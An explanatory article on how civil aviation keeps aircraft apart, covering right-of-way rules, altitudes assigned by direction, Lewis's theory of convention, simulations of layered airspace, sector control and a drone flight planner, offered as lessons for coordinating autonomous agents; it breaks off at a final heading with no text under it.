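# Coordination conventions for large populations of autonomous agents, with evidence from aviation

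## How aircraft are kept apart, and why agents need agreed rules

A coordination convention is a rule that each member of a group has reason to follow as long as the others do, although another rule could have worked as well. Driving on the right is the usual example. Agents that share a space or resource and make their own decisions, whether they are drivers, pilots or computer programs, need such a rule to settle who gives way. Civil aviation has worked on this problem for about a century, with aircraft that mostly cannot stop and wait and pilots who have never met.

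At first, pilots avoided collisions by looking out of the window and turning away from other aircraft, a practice called "see and avoid". Air traffic control began in the 1920s, as traffic grew. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook on collision-avoidance equipment from Europe's air traffic organisation, explains that looking out was never enough because a pilot may see the other aircraft too late, misjudge its motion, or turn away just as the other one turns the same way. Controllers make mistakes too, so most airliners now also carry TCAS, a cockpit computer that detects an imminent collision and tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

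### Conflict and loss of separation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flight. Its *ATM Operational Concept Document* (ATM is air traffic management) supplies most of the vocabulary used here. A separation minimum is the smallest distance between an aircraft and a hazard that keeps the risk of collision acceptably low. A conflict is a situation in which an aircraft and a hazard may come closer than the separation minimum. ICAO counts terrain, weather and the turbulent wake of other aircraft among the hazards, but this section deals with conflicts between two aircraft.

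The separation minimum has a horizontal and a vertical part. In the United States, FAA's *Radar Separation*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration's standing orders to controllers, generally requires 5 nautical miles between aircraft en route, and often 3 miles near airports, where the radar antenna is closer. FAA's *Altitude Assignment and Verification* sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet up to about 41,000 feet and generally 2,000 feet above that. Aircraft need only one of the two, and a loss of separation occurs only when a pair has neither, according to SKYbrary's *Loss of Separation* (2025), an entry in an aviation safety encyclopedia.

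Two airliners are flying at 35,000 feet on crossing routes. Eight minutes before they cross, the controller's equipment predicts that they will pass 3 miles apart, which is a conflict. The controller sends one up to 36,000 feet, so they pass with 1,000 feet between them and no loss of separation occurs. If nobody had acted, they would have passed 3 miles apart at the same height, which is a loss of separation but nowhere near a collision, and the passengers would probably have noticed nothing.

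Researchers do not all use the words this way. *An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity* (2026) defines a conflict as a loss of separation that has actually happened, and *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016) does much the same, with a minimum separation of only 500 feet. Counts of "conflicts" from different studies may therefore not be comparable. Below, a conflict means a predicted loss of separation that somebody can still act on.

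### Three layers, in order of time

ICAO divides collision prevention into three layers, which EUROCONTROL describes as barriers, each meant to stop whatever gets past the one before it.

Strategic conflict management is the first layer. Planners design routes that keep streams of traffic apart, keep demand within the capacity of each piece of airspace, and put flights in sequence. Strategic deconfliction is the part of this work that removes conflicts from flight plans before take-off. ICAO uses "strategic" more broadly to mean only "in advance of tactical", so on a long flight a strategic change can come hours after departure. This layer only needs to reduce conflicts to a number the next layer can manage.

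Separation provision is the layer most people picture as air traffic control. It is a repeating process of detecting a conflict from current positions and predicted paths, choosing a solution, getting the aircraft to fly it, and checking that it works. Resolving conflicts in flight by changing speed, height or heading is called tactical deconfliction. ICAO adds that each new path should itself be checked for conflicts, since turning away from one aircraft can bring an aircraft closer to another.

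Collision avoidance begins when separation has broken down. A controller may intervene after a ground-based alarm, or the pilots may act on what they see or on a TCAS instruction. If these measures fail, EUROCONTROL notes, only chance can prevent a collision. ICAO does not allow designers to count collision-avoidance equipment when they calculate whether separation provision is safe enough. Otherwise, they could use each improvement in collision avoidance to justify weaker separation provision.

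Keeping aircraft apart depends on knowing where they are. FLYING magazine lists the main sources that controllers use. Primary radar picks up the echo from an aircraft's body. Secondary radar relies on the transponder, an onboard device that answers radio interrogations with the aircraft's identity and altitude. With ADS-B, an aircraft broadcasts its own position. Transponders and ADS-B provide much more information than an echo, but only about aircraft that carry working equipment. According to EUROCONTROL, other aircraft's collision-avoidance computers cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is missing or broken.

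ICAO also requires that it be unambiguous, before any conflict arises, who is responsible for resolving it. ICAO calls this party the "separator". By default, the separator is the airspace user (the pilot's side), but a control service takes over where safety or the design of the system calls for it. The separator can also differ by hazard. For example, the pilot may look after terrain and weather while the controller looks after other traffic. One party can temporarily hand the role to another, provided both know what will end the arrangement.

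### Three ways to settle who gives way

The layers describe when somebody acts. A separate matter is who decides, and aviation has three methods, which it mixes freely.

An authority writes fixed rules long in advance, and each pilot needs very little information to apply them on the spot. When two aircraft converge, the one on the right has the right of way, and when one overtakes another, the one in front has it. Some rules work even if a pilot doesn't know the other aircraft exists. For example, the FAA assigns odd altitudes (in thousands of feet) to flights on magnetic courses from 0 to 179 degrees and even ones to courses from 180 to 359, up to about 41,000 feet, so that opposing streams pass above and below each other without anyone having to decide at the time.

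Under central planning, one authority makes the decisions. This may be a planning office working hours ahead or a controller working minutes ahead. Pilots need to know only their own instructions, but the authority needs to know nearly everything, including aircraft positions and intentions, the weather, and the capacity of every runway and stretch of airspace. ICAO acknowledges that this is difficult because the information can change while planners are still deciding, and nobody can forecast the weather exactly or model with certainty how one intervention will affect the traffic as a whole.

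In negotiation, the affected parties settle the matter among themselves. Each must know what it wants and what it would accept in exchange, and they need a way to communicate and time to do so. Negotiation therefore suits the hours before a flight better than its last seconds. Airlines trade slots this way, where a slot is a time at which one flight may take off, land or enter a busy area. ICAO's concept extends negotiation to whole flights. The user and the system agree on a path based on the user's wishes and the system's constraints, and they revise the agreement if the aircraft strays from the path. Because one party to the agreement also runs the airspace, this form of negotiation still involves a good deal of central planning.

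### Climb or descend

All three methods have to solve a problem that is easiest to see with two aircraft and no controller. The aircraft are approaching each other head-on at the same height, and each can climb or descend. They pass safely if one climbs and the other descends, but collide if both make the same choice. In the table, 1 means a safe passage and 0 means a collision, with A's result first.

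| | B climbs | B descends |
|---|---|---|
| **A climbs** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A descends** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), drew the same table for a telephone call that cuts off. Both people want to resume, but they stay disconnected if both ring back, because each finds the line busy, or if both wait. Lewis used the term "coordination problems" for cases in which the parties' interests largely coincide, there are at least two good outcomes, and each party's best choice depends on what the other does. The difficulty comes from having more than one good outcome. If only "A climbs, B descends" were safe, both pilots could work that out and do it.

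Lewis argues that A cannot predict B by reasoning alone. A can put itself in B's place, but B's reasoning includes a guess about A, which includes a guess about B, and so on without limit. This produces an answer only if an expectation about what one of them will actually do comes in from outside at some level. Suppose that A and B are identical computers with identical information. However clever their program is, the same input gives the same output, so both aircraft climb or both descend, which are the two fatal cells of the table.

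Choosing at random helps a little. If each aircraft independently climbs with probability p and otherwise descends, they choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half, so at best they fail half the time. That may be acceptable for machines that can try again quickly, since ten failures in a row happen only about once in a thousand times, but two airliners closing on each other at 16 miles a minute do not have time for ten tries.

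Two agents do better by following one coin toss that both can see than by randomising separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. If each randomises separately, in the proportions that leave neither with a reason to change, the expected payoff is 2/3 each. If both follow one public coin toss, it is 3/2 each. A traffic light works on the same principle. Two aircraft sharing a public coin would still need a way to decide which of them is A before they could follow a rule such as "heads, A climbs".

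Two agents in otherwise identical positions need a tie-break rule, an agreed way to give them different roles based on a difference both can observe. Lewis's example comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where local calls used to cut off after three minutes. By habit, the original caller rang back. Lewis notes that it could as well have been the person called, the alphabetically first or the older. Everyone in Oberlin followed the same rule, which gave the two people on any call different roles. The rule for odd and even altitudes works the same way, but it uses compass direction instead of who made the original call.

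In Lewis's first definition, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity solves it. His later version adds that all this must be common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on) and that another regularity could have solved the problem instead.

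The expectations can come from explicit agreement, from one solution standing out, or from precedent. Precedent is less reliable than it looks because people can read it in more than one way. Suppose I rang you yesterday, the line dropped, and I rang back. Today you ring me and it drops again. "Do what we did yesterday" could mean that I ring back, or that the original caller does, who is now you. People mostly notice the same analogies and get by, but that isn't reliable enough for aircraft with only seconds to act, which is a good reason to write the rule down.

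Two objections to Lewis bear on aviation. One, made by several critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that his analysis omits the fact that people enforce conventions and think others *ought* to follow them. This applies to the rules of the air, which are law. Lewis replied, writing about road traffic, that the police don't matter because he would drive on the left if everyone else did, whatever the fine. His reply seems right for two aircraft about to collide.

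The other, stronger objection is that giving way uses fuel and time, so each party may prefer that the other do it. Lewis's account can accommodate a mild conflict of this kind. In the encyclopedia's telephone table, the person who calls back pays for the call and gets a payoff of 1 while the other gets 2, but both do better than the 0 they would get by not talking. But the economist Robert Sugden points to rules such as "whoever already has the thing keeps it", which can be stable even though each person would be happier if the others always yielded. These are not conventions in Lewis's sense, because nobody who follows them wants everyone else to follow them just as firmly. Competition for airport slots looks more like Sugden's case than the telephone call, so Lewis's account fits collision avoidance closely but the sharing of scarce capacity less well.

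### Why numbers matter

Ten times as many aircraft means about a hundred times as many possible conflicts, because any two aircraft could conflict. Each of n aircraft can meet n − 1 others, so counting each pair once gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950 and a thousand form 499,500.

Not every possible conflict occurs. *Aircraft Conflict Resolution* (2024) describes a program that generates test problems for conflict-solving software. The program takes n(n − 1)/2 as the maximum number of conflicts and makes between 5 and 25 per cent of the pairs conflict. At 5 per cent, ten aircraft have about 2 conflicts and a hundred have about 248. The hundredfold growth holds only if that percentage stays the same, as it roughly would if the extra aircraft flew the same routes through the same airspace. The percentage falls if the aircraft are spread over a wider area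 or more altitudes, and much of the strategic layer exists to reduce it.

Real figures are harder to interpret. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Separation minima infringements* (2025) records as many reported losses of separation in 2023 as in 2019, but 7 per cent more per 10,000 flights. It attributes this partly to growing and more concentrated traffic. But the same number of reports at a higher rate means there were fewer flights in 2023, so traffic volume cannot explain the difference. More concentrated traffic might, as might the weather and human behaviour, which the office also mentions.

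The growth in pairs affects the three methods differently. When traffic grows tenfold, an authority that checks every pair has a hundred times the work, whereas a single aircraft that looks out only for itself goes from watching 9 others to watching 99. Pairwise rules have another advantage in heavy traffic, because each encounter needs only two aircraft to conform. Lewis imagines a millionaire who will share out his fortune if each of a thousand men sends him $10, but will keep the money if even one fails to. If each man were 99.9 per cent reliable, all thousand would pay only about 37 per cent of the time. At the same reliability, both aircraft in an encounter would follow a climb-or-descend rule 99.8 per cent of the time. The remaining two failures per thousand conflicts matter little with the 2 conflicts among ten aircraft. With the 248 among a hundred, there is an average of one failure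 for every two groups of that size, and another layer has to catch it.

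## Fixed rules: right of way and altitudes assigned by direction

A right-of-way rule determines which of two pilots yields and which carries on, even if they have never spoken. ICAO's *Annex 2* (2024) contains the worldwide version. The British version, UK CAA's *SERA.3210 Right-of-way*, matches it almost word for word. The American version, eCFR's *Right-of-way rules* (part of the online edition of US federal regulations), differs in a few places.

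### Who yields to whom

| Situation | Who gives way | What the pilots must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Converging at about the same height | The aircraft with the other on its right | Which side the other is on |
| Head-on | Both, by turning right | Whether the other is coming straight at them |
| Overtaking | The aircraft behind, by turning right | Whether the approach is from the rear |
| Two aircraft coming in to land | The higher one | Relative height, and who is already on final approach |
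| Different types converging | Powered aeroplanes to airships, airships to gliders, gliders to balloons | What type the other aircraft is |

When two aircraft on crossing paths are about to collide, exactly one has the other on its right, because if B is on A's right, A is on B's left. The converging rule, which requires that aircraft to give way, is a good tie-break because both pilots can see which one it is without using a radio. ICAO's wording covers only two aircraft, and the rule works less well with three. If three aircraft fly towards one point from directions 120 degrees apart, each has another on its right, so all three must give way.

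When two aircraft meet head-on, the rule gives both pilots the same role. Each turns right, and because they face opposite ways, the turns carry them apart. Two identical computers would therefore succeed here, though they would fail at the climb-or-descend problem. Turning left would work just as well if both did it. Neither text gives an angle at which "head-on" becomes "converging", but this does little harm. A pilot with the other aircraft slightly to the right can turn right under either rule, because turning right is also how to pass behind crossing traffic.

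Under ICAO rules, an aircraft is overtaking if it approaches from within 70 degrees of directly behind another, where at night its pilot could see neither of the coloured lights on the other's wingtips. The overtaking aircraft must then keep clear until it is entirely past. Without that clause, the roles could switch halfway through, because pilots must yield to traffic on their right and the slower pilot would have to yield as the faster aircraft drew level on that side.

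When the lower of two landing aircraft has priority, each pilot has a reason to dive below the other. Both texts therefore forbid the lower pilot to cut in front of an aircraft on final approach. The US rule also forbids landing pilots to use their priority to force another aircraft off the runway if it has already landed and is trying to make way.

The order of types roughly follows how easily each can get out of the way, which a balloon can hardly do. Under ICAO's rules, powered aeroplanes yield to airships, but all powered aircraft also yield to any aircraft seen to be towing. Read literally, these rules require an airship and an aeroplane towing a glider to give way to each other. The US text gives the towing aircraft right of way. But it applies the "on the right" test only to aircraft of the same category and does not rank aeroplanes against helicopters, which leaves a gap when the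 two converge. US regulators have proposed a separate right-of-way rule for drones.

ICAO requires the aircraft with priority to hold its heading and speed, so that the yielding pilot can predict where it will be. The US rule has no such requirement. Under the ICAO rule, the pilot with priority must still take whatever action will best avert a collision, but *Annex 2* does not specify when to stop holding course and take that action.

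### Why pilots miss each other

None of these rules helps a pilot who hasn't seen the other aircraft. US law requires pilots to keep watch whenever the weather permits, even when flying on instruments, and ICAO recommends it in every class of airspace.

Other aircraft are hardest to spot when they are on a collision course. Two aircraft flying straight towards a collision at constant speed stay at the same bearing from each other, so each appears as a motionless dot in the other's windscreen. At one nautical mile, a light aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan spans about a third of a degree, less than the full moon. Its apparent size doubles each time the distance halves, so most of the growth comes in the last few seconds. The converging rule adds another difficulty, because the pilot of a light aeroplane usually sits on the left and must yield to traffic on the right, the far side of the cockpit.

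In *Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (1991), John Andrews of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory measured how often pilots see another aircraft without being warned of it. They saw it in 36 of 64 staged encounters (56 per cent), at a median distance of 0.99 nautical miles. An FAA advisory circular estimates that, after seeing another aircraft, a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to recognise it, realise it is on a collision course, decide what to do and get the aeroplane to respond. Two light aircraft meeting head-on, each flying at 120 knots, would cover 0.99 nautical miles in about 15 seconds, which leaves between two and three seconds to spare. Two airliners closing at 16 miles a minute would cover it in under four seconds.

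If each pilot in an encounter independently spotted the other at the rate in Andrews's trials, neither would see the other about 19 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because haze hides both aircraft at once. In the same trials, a traffic alert made a pilot's search about eight times as effective, so a large part of the problem is that pilots don't know where to look.

### Altitudes assigned by direction

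Pilots need only a compass and an altimeter to follow the rule that puts eastbound flights at odd thousands of feet and westbound flights at even ones. AOPA, an American pilots' association, notes that such rules also help pilots anticipate where opposing traffic should be. Their main benefit is fewer conflicts, and the reduction can be calculated.

With a separation minimum of 5 miles, each aircraft in effect sweeps a strip 10 miles wide relative to other traffic at the same height. The strip's length is the relative speed multiplied by the time one looks ahead. Any aircraft in the strip is in conflict with the one sweeping it, so doubling the relative speed doubles the strip's length and the expected number of conflicts.

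For two aircraft with the same speed v and headings that differ by an angle d, the relative speed is 2v sin(d/2). It is zero for parallel flight and 2v head-on. Now suppose that headings are spread evenly over a range a, measured in radians. Small differences between two randomly chosen headings are then more common than large ones: the probability density of d is (2/a)(1 − d/a), which falls steadily to zero at d = a. Multiplying the relative speed by this density and integrating from 0 to a gives the mean:

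mean relative speed = (8v/a)(1 − (2/a) sin(a/2))

Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues at Delft University of Technology derived this formula and tested it in simulation in *Three-dimensional conflict count models for unstructured and layered airspace designs* (2018). They used eight flight levels and changed only the range of headings allowed at each. No simulated aircraft steered to avoid another, so the counts reflect only the layout of the airspace.

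| Headings allowed at each level | Mean relative speed | Predicted fall in conflicts between cruising aircraft | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (360 degrees) | 1.27v | – | – |
| 180 degrees | 0.93v | 27.3% | 27.9% |
| 90 degrees | 0.51v | 60.1% | 63.3% |
| 45 degrees | 0.26v | 79.6% | 79.2% |

At the 400 knots used in the simulation, the mean relative speed falls from 509 knots when each level allows all headings to 104 knots when it allows only a 45-degree band. Conflicts fall in the same proportion only because each level holds as many aircraft as before. If most flights went the same way, a strict rule would crowd them onto a few levels and lose some of the benefit. *How Do Layered Airspace Design Parameters Affect Airspace Capacity and Safety?* (Hoekstra, Maas and colleagues, 2016) suggests giving busy directions more levels.

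They also separate the effect of sorting by direction from the effect of using more levels. In their example, moving 100 aircraft from one height to ten levels under the odd-and-even rule cuts conflicts by a factor of 15. Spreading the aircraft out removes 91 per cent of the conflicts, and sorting them by direction removes 27 per cent of the rest. The 27 per cent is the fairer measure of the direction rule's contribution, since nobody would put 100 aircraft at one height.

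That figure is modest because the rule splits the compass only in two. A flight heading 001 degrees and one heading 179 both count as eastbound, so they use the same levels even though they fly almost head-on. Some countries with mostly north–south traffic divide the compass at east and west instead. Narrower bands of headings reduce the problem further, but they leave fewer levels for each direction, so a flight may have to cruise at a height that wastes fuel.

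The rule also doesn't reduce conflicts involving aircraft that are climbing or descending, because they have to pass through other flights' levels. In the main Delft experiment, 18 per cent of aircraft were doing so at any moment, but with 45-degree bands they were involved in 77.8 per cent of all conflicts. Conflicts between cruising aircraft fell by 79 per cent, but those involving climbing or descending aircraft stayed constant, so the total fell by a little under half. Unequal speeds matter less. When Sunil and colleagues let speeds vary between 350 and 450 knots, the mean relative speed in a 45-degree band rose by about 10 per cent, because fast aircraft caught up with slow ones.

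### How much structure is best

If some structure helps, more might help further. The Metropolis project, which Sunil, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Metropolis*, introduced, tested this on an imaginary city full of small personal aircraft. The fullest results are in Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017), *Analysis of Airspace Structure and Capacity for Decentralized Separation Using Fast-Time Simulations*. The project compared four designs:

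- Full Mix had no structure. Aircraft flew straight to their destinations at whatever height used least fuel.
- Layers assigned each 45-degree range of headings its own band of altitude, 300 feet deep. Aircraft could still fly direct.
- Zones sent traffic along one-way rings and spokes, much like a city's ring roads, at any height.
- Tubes was a fixed network. Before take-off, each flight reserved a time at every junction on its route, first come, first served. If no route was free it waited for up to 30 minutes, after which the planner cancelled it.

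In the first three, each aircraft carried software that looked 60 seconds ahead and steered around conflicts. Tubes relied only on its reservations. The researchers ran each design with 2,625, 3,375, 4,125 and 4,875 aircraft in the air at once over 1,600 square nautical miles. The highest count is about three aircraft per square nautical mile, so they reduced the separation minimum to 0.135 nautical miles (250 metres) horizontally and 150 feet vertically. The main experiment simulated more than six million flights.

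Layers performed best overall. It had far fewer losses of separation per flight than Zones or Tubes and was safer than Full Mix. Full Mix was the most efficient, as measured by the work done by the engines, with Layers a close second and Tubes last.

Layers and Full Mix differed most clearly when aircraft turned to avoid each other. In Full Mix at the higher densities, these turns created so many new conflicts that switching on the avoidance software raised the total number of conflicts by about half, although it still prevented most of them from becoming losses of separation. In Layers, the software reduced conflicts at every density because neighbouring aircraft were already flying in similar directions and had more room to move aside without causing further conflicts.

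Tubes had conflicts even though its planner approved only conflict-free routes, because the planner did not account for the wind, which blew at 12 to 22 knots. Aircraft drifted off schedule in a network with almost no spare room, and nothing on board corrected for the drift. Tubes also turned away so many flights that it handled fewer at the highest demand than the other designs did at the second-lowest. When the researchers added up to 32 rogue aircraft that flew at random, Tubes aircraft could avoid them only by changing speed, which made them miss their reserved times and caused further losses of separation with one another. In the other three designs, total losses of separation hardly changed.

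This test is slightly unfair to detailed planning. A planner that allowed for wind, left wider margins or optimised all flights together would have done better, as would aircraft that could correct their own drift. Sunil, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of Traffic Structure on Airspace Capacity*, also attribute the result to the pattern of demand. Trips in the simulated city ran in all directions, so fixed routes lengthened them and concentrated traffic at the junctions. Fixed routes might work better where most trips follow the same corridor.

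Ramée and Mavris found in *Development of a Framework to Compare Low-Altitude Unmanned Air Traffic Management Systems* that the effect of sorting aircraft by heading varied greatly with the algorithms used and the rules for entering the airspace. The Metropolis result therefore supports light structure for aircraft that also avoid each other in flight. *Metropolis II*, by Veytia, Badea and colleagues, describes a successor project that examined the value of central control.

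### The navigation paradox

A rule that sends aircraft to particular heights and routes can also make a failure more dangerous. In the 1960s Peter Reich, a British analyst working out how far apart to space flights over the Atlantic, noticed that better navigation sometimes raises the risk of collision, which engineers call the navigation paradox.

Suppose two aircraft pass over the same spot at the same moment, cruising in a band 10,000 feet deep, and nobody intervenes. If each picks its height at random, they are within 1,000 feet of each other 19 per cent of the time. If they use ten fixed levels 1,000 feet apart, they share a level 10 per cent of the time, so fixed levels roughly halve the losses of separation. But they collide only if they are within about 40 feet of each other vertically, roughly the height of a Boeing 737. Random heights bring them that close 0.8 per cent of the time,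 while perfectly held levels do so 10 per cent of the time, about twelve times as often. Assigning levels by direction lowers that ratio to about nine, because aircraft at the same level then meet less often. Robert Patlovany's *U.S. Aviation Regulations Increase Probability of Midair Collisions* (1997) reports a ratio of six from a simulation.

Precise steering has the same effect sideways. Suppose two airliners with 35-metre wingspans fly in opposite directions along the same route and, by mistake, at the same height. If their sideways errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one nautical mile, as they might with older equipment, their wings overlap in about 1 per cent of passes. With satellite navigation accurate to 10 metres, they overlap in about 99 per cent. On 29 September 2006, a business jet and a Gol Boeing 737 collided at 37,000 feet over the Amazon while flying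 in opposite directions on the same airway. The jet's winglet cut into the airliner's wing, and all 154 people on the airliner died.

This is a serious objection, but it applies only after somebody has made a mistake, such as flying at the wrong level. Precise navigation also prevents many mistakes, because fewer aircraft stray from their assigned paths. Random heights would give controllers about twice as many conflicts to resolve, in return for better odds of avoiding a collision in the few they missed. That would be a poor trade wherever controllers and cockpit equipment catch nearly all conflicts, but it looks more attractive where pilots can only look out for other aircraft.

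In practice, aviation keeps the assigned levels but varies how far aircraft fly from the centre of their route. Under the strategic lateral offset procedure, pilots over oceans and remote areas may choose to fly up to 2 nautical miles to the right of the centreline. If everyone picked at random among the centreline, 1 mile and 2 miles, two aircraft going the same way would fly the same line one time in three. Two going opposite ways would do so one time in nine, because their offsets take them to opposite sides and they share a line only if both stay on the centreline. Where the equipment allows steps of a tenth of a mile, there are 21 choices, and the chances fall to one in 21 and one in 441. Pilots don't choose evenly, so the real benefit is smaller, and offsets do little for crossing traffic. Offsets also need wide gaps between neighbouring routes, which oceanic airspace has and busy continental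 airspace often lacks.

### Social laws

Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz presented a general model of such rules in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995). In the model, each agent is always in one of several states and has several possible actions in each. A social law forbids certain actions in certain states. A designer sets the law in advance so that agents don't have to negotiate whenever they meet. A law is useful if every agent still has a plan for getting from any important state to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do.

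A law can fail by being too loose or too strict. In one of Shoham and Tennenholtz's examples, robots move about a square grid. The designer can prevent every collision by making all the robots move continuously, in step, along a single loop that passes through every cell. The robots need no sensors or communication, but on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, a robot must make 9,999 moves to reach the cell just behind it. Shoham and Tennenholtz also constructed more complicated traffic laws that allow much shorter journeys, provided there are not too many robots for the size of the grid.

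Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means that a proposed law can be checked quickly, but every known method of finding one can become impractically slow as the problem grows. With only ten states and four actions in each, a designer must decide whether to forbid each of 40 state-action pairs, which gives more than a trillion possible laws. Some restricted versions are easy, and a designer who cannot search every law can still simulate a few promising ones, as the Metropolis researchers did with their four.

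## Central control: one authority plans for everyone

Under central control, pilots don't have to work out who yields, because a controller on the ground tells them. No one person could watch a whole country's traffic, so authorities divide the airspace into sectors, each with fixed boundaries and usually its own radio frequency. One controller, often with an assistant, keeps the flights in each sector apart.

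### How a controller separates aircraft

Before a flight enters a sector, a computer sends that sector's controller the route and height from the flight plan. If the controller sees that two flights' paths will meet, they can ask the previous sector's controller to hand over one of the flights at a different height.

When the pilot calls in, the controller issues clearances, which are instructions or permissions such as "climb to 35,000 feet". The pilot repeats each one, and the controller listens for mistakes. If the pilot answers "36,000", the controller can correct the error before the aircraft climbs into another aircraft's level. This read-back uses radio time, which is scarce because everyone on a frequency shares one channel. If two people transmit at once, one or both messages may be lost, and controllers have no equipment to alert them when this happens, according to *Midair Collision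 over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a collision near Washington.

If the controller misses a conflict, a ground computer may detect it. The computer projects each aircraft's path forward, typically by no more than two minutes because longer predictions cause too many false alarms. The American version runs separate checks for aircraft converging in a straight line, aircraft manoeuvring towards each other, and aircraft already too close. It gives the same alarm for all three, so the controller must work out how urgent the situation is. The NTSB cites a 2007 analysis of 607 alerts, in which controllers did not respond to 44 per cent of those near airports. When they did act, it was usually before the alarm sounded. An estimated 81 to 87 per cent of alerts are nuisance alerts, and so many false alarms can dull a controller's response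 to a real one.

As the flight nears the sector boundary, the controller offers it to the next sector. Once the next controller accepts, the first gives the pilot the new frequency, and the pilot calls in again. The two controllers must also agree on who will resolve any conflict near the boundary.

### Why more sectors help less and less

A sector 60 nautical miles square can hold 169 aircraft at a single height, spaced 5 miles apart in 13 rows of 13. No controller could keep track of nearly that many, so controllers' attention usually limits traffic well before space does. In the two minutes before the Washington collision, the tower controller and pilots exchanged 29 transmissions, about one every four seconds, while he had up to 12 aircraft to watch. He later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" some minutes earlier, when he had about ten. In another study that the NTSB cites, expert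 tower controllers' average times to notice an abnormal event ranged from 14 to 204 seconds.

One remedy is to split the sector and add a controller, but every new boundary adds a hand-over. Suppose each flight takes a controller 30 seconds of hand-over work in every sector it crosses, plus 90 seconds of other work shared equally among the sectors along its route. If each controller can be busy for 45 minutes (2,700 seconds) of every hour, k sectors in a row can handle 2,700/(30 + 90/k) flights an hour.

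| Sectors in a row | Flights an hour | Flights an hour per controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 23 |
| 2 | 36 | 18 |
| 4 | 51 | 13 |
| 8 | 65 | 8 |

These controllers cannot handle more than 90 flights an hour, however many sectors there are, because at that rate hand-overs take up all their working time. The figures are invented, but any fixed time per hand-over produces the same pattern.

If traffic doubles, the number of conflicts roughly quadruples, so splitting the sector in two still leaves each half with about twice as many conflicts as the whole sector had before. Small sectors also leave less time to act. An airliner flying at 480 knots crosses an 80-mile sector in ten minutes and a 20-mile sector in two and a half.

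Controllers at Washington's Reagan National Airport disagreed about this trade-off. The tower could assign aeroplanes and helicopters to separate controllers or give both to one. Some controllers told the NTSB that combining the jobs reduced their workload because they no longer had to coordinate with a colleague. Others preferred having a second controller watching the traffic and less talk on each frequency. Both views are reasonable, since coordination is worth the time when traffic is heavy but not when it is light. On the night of the collision, splitting the jobs would have left one controller with seven aeroplanes and the other with five helicopters, and the NTSB concluded that the tower should have split them.

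### Planning every flight at once

A computer can do all the planning and resolve conflicts before takeoff. Bereziat, Cafieri and Vidosavljevic of ENAC, the French civil aviation university, designed such a planner for delivery drones as part of the Metropolis II project. They tested it on a simulated Vienna, where drones climb vertically, follow the streets at a single height and descend vertically at their destination.

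The planner chooses three things for each flight: a route from a short list of alternatives, one of 16 flight levels, and a departure slot, expressed as a delay after the preferred time. Speeds are fixed, so these choices determine when the drone will pass each junction:

passing time = time on the chosen route without delay + departure delay + time to climb to the chosen level

Two drones that cruise through the same junction at the same level must keep 32 metres apart. At 10 metres a second, that requires a gap of 3.2 seconds. For every such pair, A and B, the planner must satisfy one of two conditions:

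A's passing time + 3.2 ≤ B's passing time, or B's passing time + 3.2 ≤ A's passing time

Suppose A would reach the junction after 100 seconds and B after 101. The planner can delay B by 2.2 seconds, delay A by 4.2, move one to another level or send one by another street. Delaying B looks best for these two flights, but it might put B in conflict with C at the next junction. The planner therefore considers all flights together and looks for the choices that minimise the total of delays, climbing and descending times, and time en route.

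Drones that share a whole street need larger gaps. If two of them need to fly along the same 500-metre street in opposite directions at the same level, the second cannot enter until the first has left the far end and flown another 32 metres. At 10 metres a second, this takes about 53 seconds.

Mathematicians call this a mixed-integer linear program. "Integer" refers to the yes-or-no choices, such as whether a flight takes a particular route, and "mixed" means that other quantities, such as delays, can take any value within a range. The yes-or-no choices make the problem hard. Six thousand flights form about 18 million possible pairs. Most pairs never meet, but each pair that might adds a choice of which flight goes first. The number of ways to assign 16 levels to 6,000 flights has more than 7,000 digits.

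Standard software can solve small and medium-sized cases directly. For larger ones, Bereziat and colleagues split the problem into two steps:

1. The planner assumes that every drone takes its shortest route without delay, and it assigns flight levels so as to minimise the number of losses of separation. It then fixes those levels.
2. The planner chooses routes and delays. It may now break a separation rule, but it pays a penalty proportional to how far the time gap falls short. It minimises flight time plus penalties.

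Fixing the levels first may rule out the best overall plan, and replacing a strict rule with a penalty may still let some drones come too close to each other. The researchers ran the resulting plans in a separate traffic simulator, with 20 cases for each amount of traffic. For comparison, they simulated the same flights on their shortest routes without delays, spread over the levels in the same proportions.

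| Flights an hour | Losses of separation without planning | With planning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 833 | 145 | 82% |
| 3,300 | 1,394 | 487 | 65% |
| 5,000 | 3,842 | 1,016 | 73% |
| 6,600 (6,300 elsewhere in the paper) | 5,252 | 1,793 | 65% |

The total time that drones spent too close together fell further, by 80 to 91 per cent, because the penalty is based on time rather than the number of incidents. But flights took about 10 per cent longer, or 68 to 78 seconds on an average flight of nearly 700 seconds. Detours caused most of the delay. Waiting on the ground caused less than 5 per cent of it, probably because in dense traffic a drone that leaves later to avoid one drone often comes too close to another.

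The planner improves on the first-come, first-served bookings of Tubes in the first Metropolis project. But even with complete information and control over every flight, it left about 27 losses of separation per hundred flights in the heaviest traffic, compared with 9 in the lightest. Some of these losses come from the penalty method, and others occur because the planner modelled the drones' turns and acceleration less realistically than the simulation did. Wind, which upset the schedule in Tubes, would add more. Bereziat and colleagues therefore expect the remaining conflicts to be resolved in flight. They do not report how long the planner takes to run, which matters if customers order deliveries at short notice.

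### One flight plan stops the UK's system

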